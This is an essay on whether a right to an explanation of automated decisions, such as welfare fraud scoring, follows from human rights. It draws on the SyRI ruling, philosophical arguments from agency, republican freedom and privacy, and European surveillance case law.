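# The right to an explanation of automated decisions and its grounds in human rights

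## What the claimed right is a right to

The right to an explanation is the claimed right of a person to learn how a computer system figured in a decision about them. An automated decision is any decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or partly. Public agencies, banks and employers use such systems to score, sort or flag people when deciding about benefits, credit, jobs or liberty. Several laws already contain some version of the right. Its defenders argue that it follows from human rights people have regardless of these laws, so a legislature is not free to leave it out. Many opponents think an explanation is too little to ask for, or the wrong thing to ask for, and few of them favor secrecy.

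An invented case helps to distinguish the parts of the claim. Marta lives in an EU country and receives income support. In March an insurer pays €9,000 into her account for furniture ruined by a burst pipe. Her benefits agency runs a fraud-risk system that matches bank data against the population register and gives every claimant a score between 0 and 1. The register still lists her brother at her address, although he moved out two years ago, so Marta appears to live with a second earner. Her score of 0.81 is above the 0.75 threshold for review, so it goes to a caseworker, who stops her payments pending a review. The agency sends Marta a one-sentence letter saying that it is checking her circumstances.

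She does not know what the agency recorded about her, what it concluded from the record, or how the conclusion led to the suspension. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are correct.

The entry for her brother is a mistake in the record, and such mistakes can do damage on a large scale even without sophisticated software. In the UK, some 23,000 families wrongly lost child benefit because data falsely showed they had emigrated, according to a National Audit Office report covered in the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact*. Those families needed to know that the tax authority had recorded them as living abroad, and an explanation of an algorithm would have been of little use to them.

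The bank balance is different because the figure is correct. The system treats a sharp rise as a sign of hidden assets, and that conclusion is false. A conclusion about a person drawn from data is an inference, and Marta cannot fix this one by correcting her file. The Dutch government gave this indicator as an example when it introduced SyRI, a welfare-fraud system. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the system in detail.

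A person then took the step from the flag to the suspension, which is easy to overlook. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and it insists that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department had told MPs in a written answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, but neither establishes how much weight the official who opens the file gives to a flag, which may be the whole question for Marta.

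### Four things she might be told

The least Marta could get is notice that monitoring, profiling or an automated decision is taking place. (Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.) She would learn that the agency scores claimants and that a score played a part in the suspension. This is little information, but she cannot ask for anything else without it, and governments do not always provide it. The SyRI legislation did not require anyone to inform people that the state had processed their data or filed a risk report on them.

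A system-level explanation describes how the system works in general, including its data, purpose and logic. Marta would read that the system compares bank balances with the population register, that sudden increases raise the score, and that scores over 0.75 go to a caseworker. An individual explanation gives the reasons for the system's result in her case. She would learn that her score was 0.81, and that the €9,000 accounted for most of it and the register entry for her brother accounted for the rest.

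This distinction comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. They add that before a decision, the agency can explain only how the system works, because there is no result yet to explain. Afterwards it can explain both the system and the result. They allow one partial exception when the model is simple and the agency discloses all of it, because a person can then in principle work out her own result in advance. In that case, Marta could have seen in February what an insurance payment would do to her score.

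A justification gives reasons showing that a decision was right or lawful, whereas an explanation describes how it came about. Suppose the agency gives Marta a complete and truthful individual explanation of her score, which was high because her balance rose. She still has no reason why a rise in her balance should cost her the rent. To justify the decision, the agency would have to cite a rule of benefits law, such as a limit on savings, and the facts that bring her under it. The attempt might well fail, because the rule might disregard insurance money. An honest search for a justification would then have exposed the error, which the agency had described in its explanation without recognizing it as one.

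Writers disagree on how explanation and justification relate. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which also shows why the decision is right and just. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, separates them, using the philosophical distinction between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (what supports it). Górski points out that nobody asks a judge for the neuron firing patterns behind a ruling. Computer scientists can use "justification" even more narrowly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition in which a justification gives reasons to believe that the prediction is correct. But a decision can be unlawful even when the prediction is correct. Marta might have savings above the limit, and the agency might still have acted unlawfully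 by stopping her money before hearing her.

When the rent is due, she may care more about how to have the outcome corrected or reviewed, and about who approved it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists these as separate functions of an explanation. She could not learn either from an account of the score, however good.

### What would make it a human right

Human rights are standards meant to protect everyone, everywhere, from the worst abuses by governments, legal systems and societies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*. They have high priority, though more important considerations can override most of them, and they usually impose duties on somebody. The "right" in "right to an explanation" can refer to three things with quite different standing.

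A moral human right rests on moral reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* quotes the philosopher James Nickel, who describes human rights as guarantees that hold whether or not a country's legal system recognises them. If Marta has a moral right to an explanation, she has it even in a state whose law doesn't mention one. A treaty right exists because states agreed to it, and it binds those states. A statutory entitlement exists because a legislature enacted it, within limits it chose, and a later legislature can repeal it.

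So an argument about one of the three rarely settles the others. If lawyers showed that no EU statute entitles Marta to an explanation, a defender of the moral right could answer that the statute is defective. Conversely, the Stanford entry gives the example of a treaty that declares free admission to national parks a human right. Free admission would then be a human right in international law, but people could still doubt that it is important enough to be called one.

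That doubt is usually called rights inflation, the concern that every addition to the list of human rights weakens the rest. Philosophers have proposed tests to limit it. A new human right should protect a very important good against common and serious threats, its burdens should be justifiable and no larger than necessary, and it should be feasible in most countries. A right to explanation meets the threat test reasonably well, at least where a score can stop someone's income. The burden and feasibility tests are harder to meet, especially for an individual explanation of a complex model's result.

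Defenders can avoid part of this difficulty by arguing that explanation is indispensable to a right already on the list, rather than proposing a new right. Philosophers call this a linkage argument; Henry Shue used one to defend a right to subsistence, on the ground that nobody can fully enjoy other rights without it. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, made a similar argument about Britain's digital welfare state. He wrote that people's rights to contest a decision and seek a remedy are "illusory" where they cannot find out that automated systems exist or how they work. A linkage argument for explanation weakens if Marta could get her money back without an explanation, or could not get it back with one.

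Under international law, the duty falls first on states, which the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) call the primary duty-bearers. States must respect rights and protect people against abuse by others, including companies, through legislation, regulation and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, but the Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law and leave legal liability largely to national law. Marta's agency is part of the state, so her human rights bind it directly. Hiring a contractor to do the scoring would not change this, because a state keeps its obligations when it privatises a service. If a bank refused her a loan on the same score, she would normally need a statute to rely on.

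Four legal texts matter most here:

- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty whose Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy.
- The European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty of 1950, protects private life in Article 8 and lets people take a state to the court in Strasbourg.
- The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law, and it lists the protection of personal data as a right separate from private life.
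- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is EU legislation, in application since 2018, that governs how public bodies and companies handle personal data.

The Covenant, the Convention and the Charter also require an effective remedy, which means that someone must examine and redress violations of a person's rights. None of the three mentions explanations of automated decisions. The closest treaty wording is in the modernised Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that this treaty entitles people to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. This wording does not exclude cases where a caseworker makes the final decision.

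### When a state may limit a right

Rights such as privacy are not absolute, so it is not enough for Marta to show that the agency looked into her bank account. In human-rights law, a measure that limits a right is an interference, and a state may interfere if the measure has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires, among other things, that the harm to the individual be proportionate to the good the measure does.

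The SyRI case shows how the test works on a system much like Marta's. The Dutch state agreed that the SyRI legislation interfered with private life under Article 8 of the Convention. The district court in The Hague accepted the aim without difficulty, because social security is a pillar of Dutch society and fighting fraud protects it. The legislation failed on necessity, which the court examined together with the legal basis. It allowed the government to combine 17 categories of data, but the government kept the risk model, the indicators and the method of analysis secret, even from the judges. With so little information, the court could not conclude that the interference was proportionate, and in February 2020 it held the legislation unlawful.

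Secrecy counted against the state here because the state had to justify its legislation to a court. That duty falls short of giving each claimant a right to an individual explanation. A government could try to satisfy a similar court by publishing a good system-level explanation and tightening the limits on data. Whether that would be enough for Marta depends on why she is supposed to have the right.

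### Where the positions part

Arguments from agency and freedom favour system-level explanation in advance. The philosopher James Griffin argues that human rights protect people's ability to form and pursue their own conception of a worthwhile life, and Marta cannot plan around a rule that she cannot see. Arguments from privacy apply as soon as the agency holds a record and a score. On this view, the agency must account for both even to claimants whose payments never stop, so notice and access to inferences come first. Arguments from fair procedure apply when somebody stands to lose something, because Marta must know the case against her in time to answer it. They give the most support to individual explanation and offer the least to people who were scored but lost nothing.

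The critics think all of this would give people the wrong thing. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes why a decision was made from whether it was correct, and argues that a person who knows only why it was made cannot check the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart would give that person rights to evidence. Górski objects to technical explanations but concludes, more mildly than the paper's title suggests, that the right to explanation should stay and should include a legal justification. Other critics would rather focus on outside audits of the systems.

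Wachter and colleagues held that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works, but other lawyers read more into it. It is also unclear how far a caseworker's involvement takes someone like Marta outside existing protection. People also disagree about how much agencies should keep secret. The Dutch government withheld the details of SyRI from its own parliament, arguing that fraudsters would use them to escape detection, and an agency that publishes its indicators does run that risk.

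The remaining disputes are factual ones about whether anyone can truthfully explain why a complex model produced a particular score, and whether people who receive explanations are any better at getting wrong decisions reversed. Negative answers would lead people to different conclusions. If nobody can truthfully explain the model behind Marta's score, a critic will conclude that she should ask for something other than an explanation, while a defender of fair procedure can conclude that the agency should not be using that model to stop anyone's benefits.

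## The argument from agency and freedom

If Marta had known in February that her agency treats a sudden rise in a claimant's balance as a sign of hidden assets, she could have prepared for the insurer's €9,000. She could have asked the insurer to pay the furniture shop directly, or sent the agency the settlement letter before the money arrived. She did neither, because nobody had told her about the rule. Philosophers who ground a right to explanation in agency think that keeping her ignorant wrongs her, quite apart from the lost income. Their arguments share a core:

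1. Human rights protect each person's capacity to form and pursue a life of their own.
2. People cannot exercise this capacity properly unless they know something about the rules by which others open or close important options to them.
3. Institutions that make opaque decisions withhold this knowledge.
4. People therefore have a claim to an explanation from those institutions.

The conclusion doesn't yet follow. People need many kinds of knowledge to run their lives, and nobody is obliged to give them most of it. The argument still needs a reason why knowledge of how an automated decision was made is different, and why the institution has to supply it.

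### Griffin's theory and the gap in it

The first premise comes from James Griffin's general theory of human rights in *On Human Rights* (2008). Griffin divides the capacity that these rights protect into three components. Autonomy is choosing one's own path through life without someone else dictating it. Minimum provision is having enough education, information and resources to make a real choice and act on it. Liberty means that others do not forcibly stop a person from pursuing the life they have chosen.

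Griffin's list includes information, but he requires only a minimum of it, which Marta already has. She chose her friends, her town and her religion, and she still directs her own life even though she doesn't know about one indicator in a fraud model. Griffin also resists extending human rights to everything that makes a life go better, and he thinks people can treat each other unfairly without violating a human right.

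Griffin also appeals to "practicalities", facts about human nature and society that help determine what a right requires, because personhood alone often leaves the right too vague to apply. A defender of a right to explanation can cite the fact that people in a modern state can hardly avoid the offices and companies that decide about their income, housing and work, often by rules that no outsider could work out.

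### Planning around an unknown rule

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, uses a thought experiment to examine how much it can harm people not to know how an automated system decides, if everything else goes well. An imaginary system, GOV-1, handles all applications for government jobs and picks better candidates than any team of people or rival program could. Applicants can demand that a non-AI system reconsider them, the government is accountable for mistakes, and the public trusts the results. Applicants only have to complete a questionnaire, but they do not know how GOV-1 weighs their answers.

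A student who wants a government career therefore cannot tell whether to work for high grades or for a place on an exchange program, or whether she should have kept her role in the student union instead of taking an extra mathematics course. She also cannot sensibly weigh the career against other things she wants, such as a family or time to learn the sitar.

Complaints about errors, bias or missing appeals do not apply to GOV-1, so if something is still wrong, it must be people's ignorance of how the system reaches its results. Vaassen explains this wrong by defining opacity. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causes of its results. A cause is, roughly, something that would change the result, or its probability, if it were altered while the other causes stayed the same. An applicant who knows she was rejected because of weak references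 knows what to fix, but if she doesn't know the causes, she doesn't know how to influence the result, however accurate and fair the system is. The same would be true if a secretive human committee made the decision.

On the planning argument, an explanation should be detailed enough to give an applicant robust patterns, for example that hardly anyone without a degree gets in. She gains nothing from a list of the nodes that became active in a neural network, even if it is true, and she doesn't need fragile patterns, such as a Twitter handle without numerals raising the chances of one narrow group by 0.02 percent. Vaassen would also give her several ways to get a better result, because the change that a program counts as smallest may be the hardest for her. Someone with a family may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode.

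The GOV-1 case makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because the student can act on what she learns. Even if the system gave most weight to where applicants were born, the explanation would help her plan, since she could stop preparing for a career that was closed to her. But an applicant who learned this at sixty, with no plans left to change, would also seem to have a complaint, and the planning argument does little to support it. Competition raises a further difficulty, because publishing the criteria helps most those who can afford to meet them. Vaassen accepts that if attending an expensive private university raised applicants' chances, it might be better overall not to disclose this.

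### When knowing changes nothing

*What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, gives more support to the sixty-year-old's complaint. It distinguishes practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, which is control over one's beliefs and attitudes, including how one makes sense of what has happened. Its test cases are two American background checks.

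Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a report listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge was against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint, which produced the report, had the address and Social Security number needed to distinguish the two women, but its "instant" product did not use them. Taylor later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her. One of these companies also attributed to her charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

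Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The apartment complex screened him with a product named CrimSAFE, which reported that he had a disqualifying record and gave no details. Mikhail had no convictions. The manager turned him away without knowing what the record contained.

Rubel and colleagues set four conditions for a claim based on practical agency:

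- The information would help the person to act.
- She needs that help because the system has restricted what she can do.
- The effects weigh heavily on a significant part of her life.
- The information would let her correct or reduce those effects.

A person's claim to an explanation is stronger if the system makes errors and is meant to judge things she is responsible for, such as crimes. Taylor's case meets all of these conditions. Once she knows that background checks mix up people with similar names, she can warn the next employer or bring a better report of her own. She also has a claim to have the false data corrected, which several of the companies refused to do.

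Arroyo learned the reason too late to use it, so her claim rests on cognitive agency. A claim of this kind requires only that the decision affect a significant part of her life. Rubel and colleagues start from the philosopher Thomas Hill's view that even a kind lie can wrong someone, because it keeps them from understanding their own situation. They think withholding important information can have the same effect. Arroyo could understand her situation without technical detail if she knew that an automated check was behind the refusal, which factors mattered, and that the check took no account of whether Mikhail was in any condition to commit a crime.

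They apply the same principles to the sentencing of Eric Loomis and to the scores of Houston schoolteachers. They conclude only that people have a defeasible claim to information, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, such as the cost of providing the information or a company's interest in keeping its plans private. This makes the view easy to accept but limits what it can achieve. A company with a model that is expensive to explain could admit that Arroyo has a claim and still argue that she should lose, and the four conditions give no way to tell when the company would be right.

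### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for a firmer right, one that obliges institutions to explain. She bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to tell those who make the rules what their interests are, adjust their conduct to existing rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of these things, and he dies without learning the charge against him.

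The argument starts from hierarchical institutions, where some people have authority over others and knowledge of the rules is scattered among many offices. Those higher up can make unfair rules or misapply fair ones, often without knowing much about the people affected. Someone who can leave may not need protection against this, but people cannot opt out of the tax office, and Vredenburgh treats a private institution as equally unavoidable when it distributes goods that justice is concerned with. In her view, the power of such institutions is legitimate only if the people under it can follow the rules and correct mistakes. Punishment is widely thought to be legitimate only if the person had a chance to obey the law, and she extends this idea to other serious decisions.

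An interest of this kind becomes a right under three conditions, which Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat. The proposed constraint on decision-makers must protect the interest better than the alternatives. And the burden the constraint imposes must be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

The second condition is harder to establish, because people might do just as well with evidence as with an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm never received an explanation, yet this evidence alone was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's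 father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have seen that a test result might be grounds for a complaint. They would need to be told why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

Vredenburgh therefore has in mind an explanation that people can use, rather than a printout of the model's workings. To have a say or contest a decision, they need the rule and the main reasons for it, which is much of what a justification provides. To plan, they need the rule and general facts about what causes the outcome it rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay their loans. They also need help using this information. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form they had forgotten to sign. Vredenburgh would give people free experts and advocates,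 some of which could be AI systems when less is at stake.

This is the most complete version of the argument, and it fits Marta well. But her advocate would need powers that the abstract rule does not provide. Marta could learn from the published rule that the agency uses the population register, but not that her brother is still listed in it.

### Power that need not answer

Republican philosophers would say that Marta was unfree even in January, before the agency had done anything to her. Their tradition goes back to ancient Rome, and Philip Pettit revived it in *Republicanism* (1997). Their standard example is an enslaved person with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could at any moment and would answer to nobody, so the enslaved person has to keep him happy. Pettit concludes that freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's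 choices at will, without having to take her interests into account.

On Griffin's account of liberty, a claimant loses no liberty until somebody stops her from doing something. Pettit's account makes her unfree as soon as officials can cut off her rent money without having to explain why. She may also begin to avoid lawful things, such as accepting a gift from her parents, in case they count against her. On this view, the argument from freedom applies more widely than the argument from planning, because it covers every claimant the agency scores, including those who never lose any money.

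Pettit thinks a powerful government can avoid dominating people if they can effectively contest what it does. They can hardly contest a decision when they don't know its grounds. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly holds that people must be able to gain broad knowledge of governing power and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque computational systems may make this impossible.

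But an agency that explains its decisions can still dominate the people subject to them. If Marta received a flawless explanation of her score but no official or court could reverse the suspension, she would understand her position better and be no freer. Vredenburgh acknowledges a similar limit in her own proposal, since a person refused a benefit cannot use an explanation to overturn the refusal without an appeals process. A republican might even prefer a regulator with full access to the system and the power to shut it down, which could control the agency without telling Marta anything. The best reply is that a regulator accountable to nobody would also dominate people. Those subject to the agency's power need some share in controlling it, which requires knowing how the agency uses it, though perhaps only in general terms.

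### From a moral claim to human-rights law

This argument does not yet give Marta a legal claim she could bring to the European Court of Human Rights. Vaassen looks for a basis for one in the court's case law, which has relied on personal autonomy in several rulings even though the European Convention on Human Rights never mentions it. If respect for autonomy requires explanations of life-changing decisions, then a right to autonomy includes a right to those explanations. Vaassen considers this approach hopeful, but notes that some of the court's judges use autonomy only as a guide to interpreting the Convention, while others find a right to autonomy in it. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the court described autonomy as an important principle behind Article 8, which protects private life, but still ruled against Diane Pretty, who had wanted an assurance that her husband would not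 be prosecuted for helping her die.

Winikoff and Sardelić (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Explanation as a Human Right*, instead reason from existing human rights to the explanations people need. As Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) summarize the argument in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, they conclude that a right to explanation can be derived from those rights in specific cases, such as discrimination by a biased machine.

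The right to an explanation might be derived from the right not to suffer discrimination. Suppose that a hiring system marks down applicants with a gap in their employment, and that most of these applicants are mothers. A rejected mother sees only the rejection, so she cannot tell whether the employer violated her right or chose a better candidate. An explanation that mentions the gap gives her something to investigate, but it won't prove her case, because she also needs to know how the system treats everyone else. Vredenburgh points out that US discrimination law uses statistical patterns for this reason, and requires employers to justify their practice once a troubling pattern appears.

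One can extend the same reasoning to other rights on the international lists:

| Existing right | Situation in which explanation could protect it |
|---|---|
| Social security | A system helps decide who receives benefits |
| Family life | A system flags a child as being at risk |
| Health | A system approves or rejects treatment |
| Housing and work | A credit score influences a landlord or an employer |

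Marta's claim would come under the first of these. But like any linkage argument, this one does not cover a person if the decision about them affects no listed right.

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest another basis for the right. If people are already entitled, legally or morally, to an explanation when a human decides, an institution should not be able to remove that entitlement by handing the decision to a machine. On this view, the duty to explain still applies when the process is automated, so how much Marta gains depends on what a caseworker would have owed her before the agency bought the system.

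### How far the argument reaches

Many important interests do not create rights. Most people care a great deal about why a partner left them, and knowing might change how they live, but the partner does not owe them an explanation. Defenders can reply that a partner has no authority over them and has a life of their own to protect, whereas a benefits agency has authority, is hard to avoid and can explain its decisions without an unreasonable burden. This reply answers the objection for moral rights in general.

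Vredenburgh's argument leaves it unclear whether the right to an explanation is a human right. She says that the interest in informed self-advocacy arises from modern institutions, not from stable features of human nature. If human rights are those that people have simply as human beings, the right she defends seems to be of a different kind. Griffin's theory contains a possible answer. Freedom of the press makes no sense in a society without a press, but Griffin can treat it as a human right because it applies a more basic right to particular social conditions. A right to an explanation could likewise apply the basic right to autonomy to societies with large bureaucracies. It would then be a human right only where a decision affects what the basic right protects, which the refusal of a store card probably does not.

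Some philosophers reject the right even in this form. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Their targets include the kind Marta wants, an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. MINT Research summarizes their view as holding that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes matter. Part of this criticism does not apply to Vredenburgh, who has already given up the general right and asks only for rules and reasons from unavoidable institutions when the stakes are high. The objection that explanations are unnecessary is harder to answer in the abstract, because it depends on whether people like Marta can get their money back without one.

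All the developed versions of the argument have a threshold that rules out absurd results, such as a right to know why a music service recommended a song. Vredenburgh holds that the right does not apply when the stakes are low. Rubel and colleagues exclude music recommendations and suggested driving routes, and they regard insurance premiums and airline prices as close calls. In a 2020 Stanford HAI interview (*HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*), Vredenburgh allowed that an employer might owe rejected applicants only a reason in general terms.

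Decisions that are minor individually can still matter together. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record, whether or not the person had one. A single advertisement may matter little to most people who see it, but Rubel and colleagues think that citizens have a claim to know about such a pattern, whatever their personal stake, because they need the information to judge how their society works. This claim supports publishing facts about the system, but it doesn't entitle each user to an explanation of each advertisement.

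Favorable decisions are harder for the argument to handle than trivial ones. A claimant whose score is 0.12 keeps her benefits, so the system has not restricted her practical agency, and it seems odd to insist that she is owed an explanation. But she also has to plan, and if she doesn't know that a sudden deposit raises the score, she may be the next to lose her payments. A favorable decision can also contain an error that hurts her later, as when an agency overpays someone and then demands the money back. And she is subject to the same power as Marta, which is all that the republican argument requires. These considerations support telling her how the system works, but they give her much less reason to demand an explanation of her own score.

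That leaves the question of when, if ever, the argument supports an individual explanation. Vredenburgh thinks that knowing the general rules is usually enough, even for correcting mistakes. Her example is an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which used an algorithm that spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose that a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would assign her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights and calculate that she had been overpaid. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without learning how the system had processed their own case.

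The example works because the mistake was in the rule and was the same for everyone. The charge in Catherine Taylor's report and the entry for Marta's brother were each an error in one person's case. A general description helps such people know where to look, but they may still have to guess which of dozens of data sources contains the error. Rubel and colleagues support an explanation of the specific decision in Arroyo's case, since nobody can defend a person against an accusation without knowing what it is. Vredenburgh's free advocate could also solve this problem, but only by obtaining the details of the case, and this would differ from an individual explanation mostly in who receives it.

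Adequate explanations may also be too hard to provide. A simple account of a complex system risks being wrong, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and tailoring accounts to each person would burden institutions heavily. *The Case Against Explainability* goes further and questions whether machine-generated explanations can support human agency at all. Vredenburgh would let institutions keep complex models and explain them through simpler, high-level rules, with experts available. But a model that has learned its criteria from data may not follow any simple rule closely enough for this to work. She accepts that there may be such cases, and her answer to them depends on what the institution is deciding. Where the stakes are high and it distributes benefits that people compete for, a more abstract and somewhat inaccurate account may be acceptable, as long as everyone is equally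 well placed to use it. Where it imposes harms or decides about entitlements, and people have no opportunity to understand how to comply, the right to an explanation forbids using the system. Marta's income support is an entitlement, so the benefits agency would have to find another way of choosing whom to review.

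## The argument from privacy and surveillance

When a claimant with a score of 0.12 keeps her benefits, the arguments from agency give little basis for saying that the benefits office owes her more than a general account of the system. The argument from privacy gives a clearer basis, since on this view she has a claim to know what information the office holds on her and what it concluded, even if neither ever affects her.

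### The census judgment

Much of the modern argument goes back to the *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* by West Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. Several citizens had complained to the court about the statute for a census planned for that year. The statute required residents to answer questions about their work, main source of income, housing and how they got to work, or be fined. It also let officials use some of the answers to correct the civil registers, and pass individual records without names to other authorities.

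The court began by observing that computers now let officials store details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with other files into a nearly complete profile. The person had little control over the accuracy or use of the data. The court thought this would affect behavior, because people who cannot tell what others know about them find it hard to make free decisions. If they expect the authorities to record who attends an assembly or joins a citizens' initiative, some will stay away. The court regarded this as a loss to everyone, since a democracy depends on people taking part.

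The German Federal Constitutional Court concluded that citizens must be able to tell "who knows what kind of personal information about them". It derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's general right of personality. This new right lets people decide, in principle, when others may obtain and use their personal data.

The words "in principle" limit the right. The court denied that anyone has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also describes their dealings with other people. The state may restrict the right to serve an overriding public interest, but only if a clear statute allows it and the restriction is proportionate. The court upheld most of the census on these terms. It struck down the provisions on correcting the registers and on passing individual records to other authorities for purposes other than research, and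 it told the legislature to add safeguards.

Marta's case illustrates the court's remark that no data can be considered insignificant any longer. Her brother's old address was harmless until somebody linked it to a benefits file. The court said that duties to notify people, inform them and delete their data were essential safeguards. It also wanted independent data protection officers, because citizens cannot see how computers process their data.

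### Evidence that surveillance changes behavior

The judges offered no evidence for their claim about behavior. Lawyers call this behavior a chilling effect, meaning that people give up something lawful because they fear what an observer might do with the information.

Researchers could measure the chilling effect of surveillance after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about internet monitoring by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped by nearly 30 percent after the revelations, and the longer-term trend changed too. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners, using search terms that people had rated for sensitivity. They found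 that searches fell for terms the raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government.

Neither study followed individuals, and public interest in terrorism may have changed that summer for other reasons. Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2016, though it was small and rather artificial. She reminded some of about 250 participants that the government monitors the internet, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American airstrikes. Participants who thought most people disagreed with them were less willing to comment after the reminder, mainly if they considered the monitoring justified.

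These results are awkward as support for notice, because people changed their behavior after they learned about the surveillance. The agency had also been watching before June 2013, but people searched freely because they didn't know. Taken at face value, the evidence suggests that an agency could avoid chilling anyone's searches by keeping its surveillance secret.

A defender of notice can answer that people learned from the Snowden stories only that someone might be watching, which is the kind of uncertainty the German court described. A letter stating exactly what information an agency holds, and what it may not do with it, might reassure them, but none of these studies tested that. The studies better support limits on what the state collects than a duty to tell people about it. The stronger argument for notice, which doesn't depend on fear, is that people cannot object to or correct a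 file they don't know exists.

### Learning what a file contains

That argument appears in international law in the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988). The committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its general comments interpret the treaty but do not bind states in the way the treaty does. Paragraph 10 says that everyone should be able to find out, in an intelligible form, whether automatic files contain data about them, which data, and for what purposes, as well as which public authorities or private bodies control those files. People should also be able to request the correction or deletion of data that are wrong or were collected or processed unlawfully.

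Marta could use such a right to discover that her agency still lists her brother as living with her. It would also have helped the British families whose records falsely showed that they had emigrated. But the committee thought of computers as a way to store records, and did not mention the conclusions computers derive from those records or how they derive them.

The committee also gave little guidance on files that the state keeps secret. In paragraph 8 it said that surveillance, wiretapping and the recording of conversations "should be prohibited", while accepting elsewhere that the law may authorize particular interferences with privacy. It did not say when the state must tell the people concerned. The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide that under Article 8 of the European Convention.

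### When the state must tell people that it watched them

An applicant normally has to show that a measure affected them personally, which is impossible for someone the state watches in secret. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights therefore let five German lawyers challenge a wiretapping law without proof that anyone had listened to their calls. The lawyers lost, and the court accepted that the state need not notify everyone it had watched afterwards. It has kept to this position since.

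In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a 2015 case about the interception of mobile phone calls, the European Court of Human Rights explained again why states need not always notify people who have been under surveillance. The threat that prompted the surveillance can last for years after the wiretap ends. Notifying the target might also reveal how the intelligence services work, what they are interested in, and even who their agents are. A lack of notice therefore does not by itself breach Article 8, but the state should inform people once it can do so without jeopardizing the purpose of the surveillance. In Germany an independent body, the G10 Commission, decided whether to notify them, and the court counted this in the German system's favor.

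Russia had nothing comparable. Its law offered remedies only to people who could prove an interception. Strasbourg Observers (2015), a blog on the court's case law, pointed out that nobody can obtain such proof if the state never notifies anyone. The court found a violation.

A state can break this circle without notifying people by letting anyone who suspects surveillance complain to a body that can examine the secret files. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), on the bulk interception of communications, the court said that such a remedy may even protect people better than notification. The body must be independent of the executive and able to give binding decisions, with reasons. The United Kingdom had such a tribunal but lost the case on other grounds, including that a minister rather than an independent body authorized the interception.

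Poland had neither notice nor such a remedy. A 2016 law let police and intelligence services monitor practically any telephone or internet user, and required providers to keep everyone's communications data for 12 months. The chair of the Warsaw bar and four people who worked for or advised campaign groups asked whether they had been targets, and the authorities replied that their methods were confidential. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found three violations of Article 8, according to *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024), its press release on *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*. One shortcoming was that the police never had to inform a target, even long afterwards, when the information could do no harm. The judges weighed this together with vague rules, weak authorization by courts and the absence of any remedy, so the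 judgment does not show that a failure to notify would violate Article 8 on its own.

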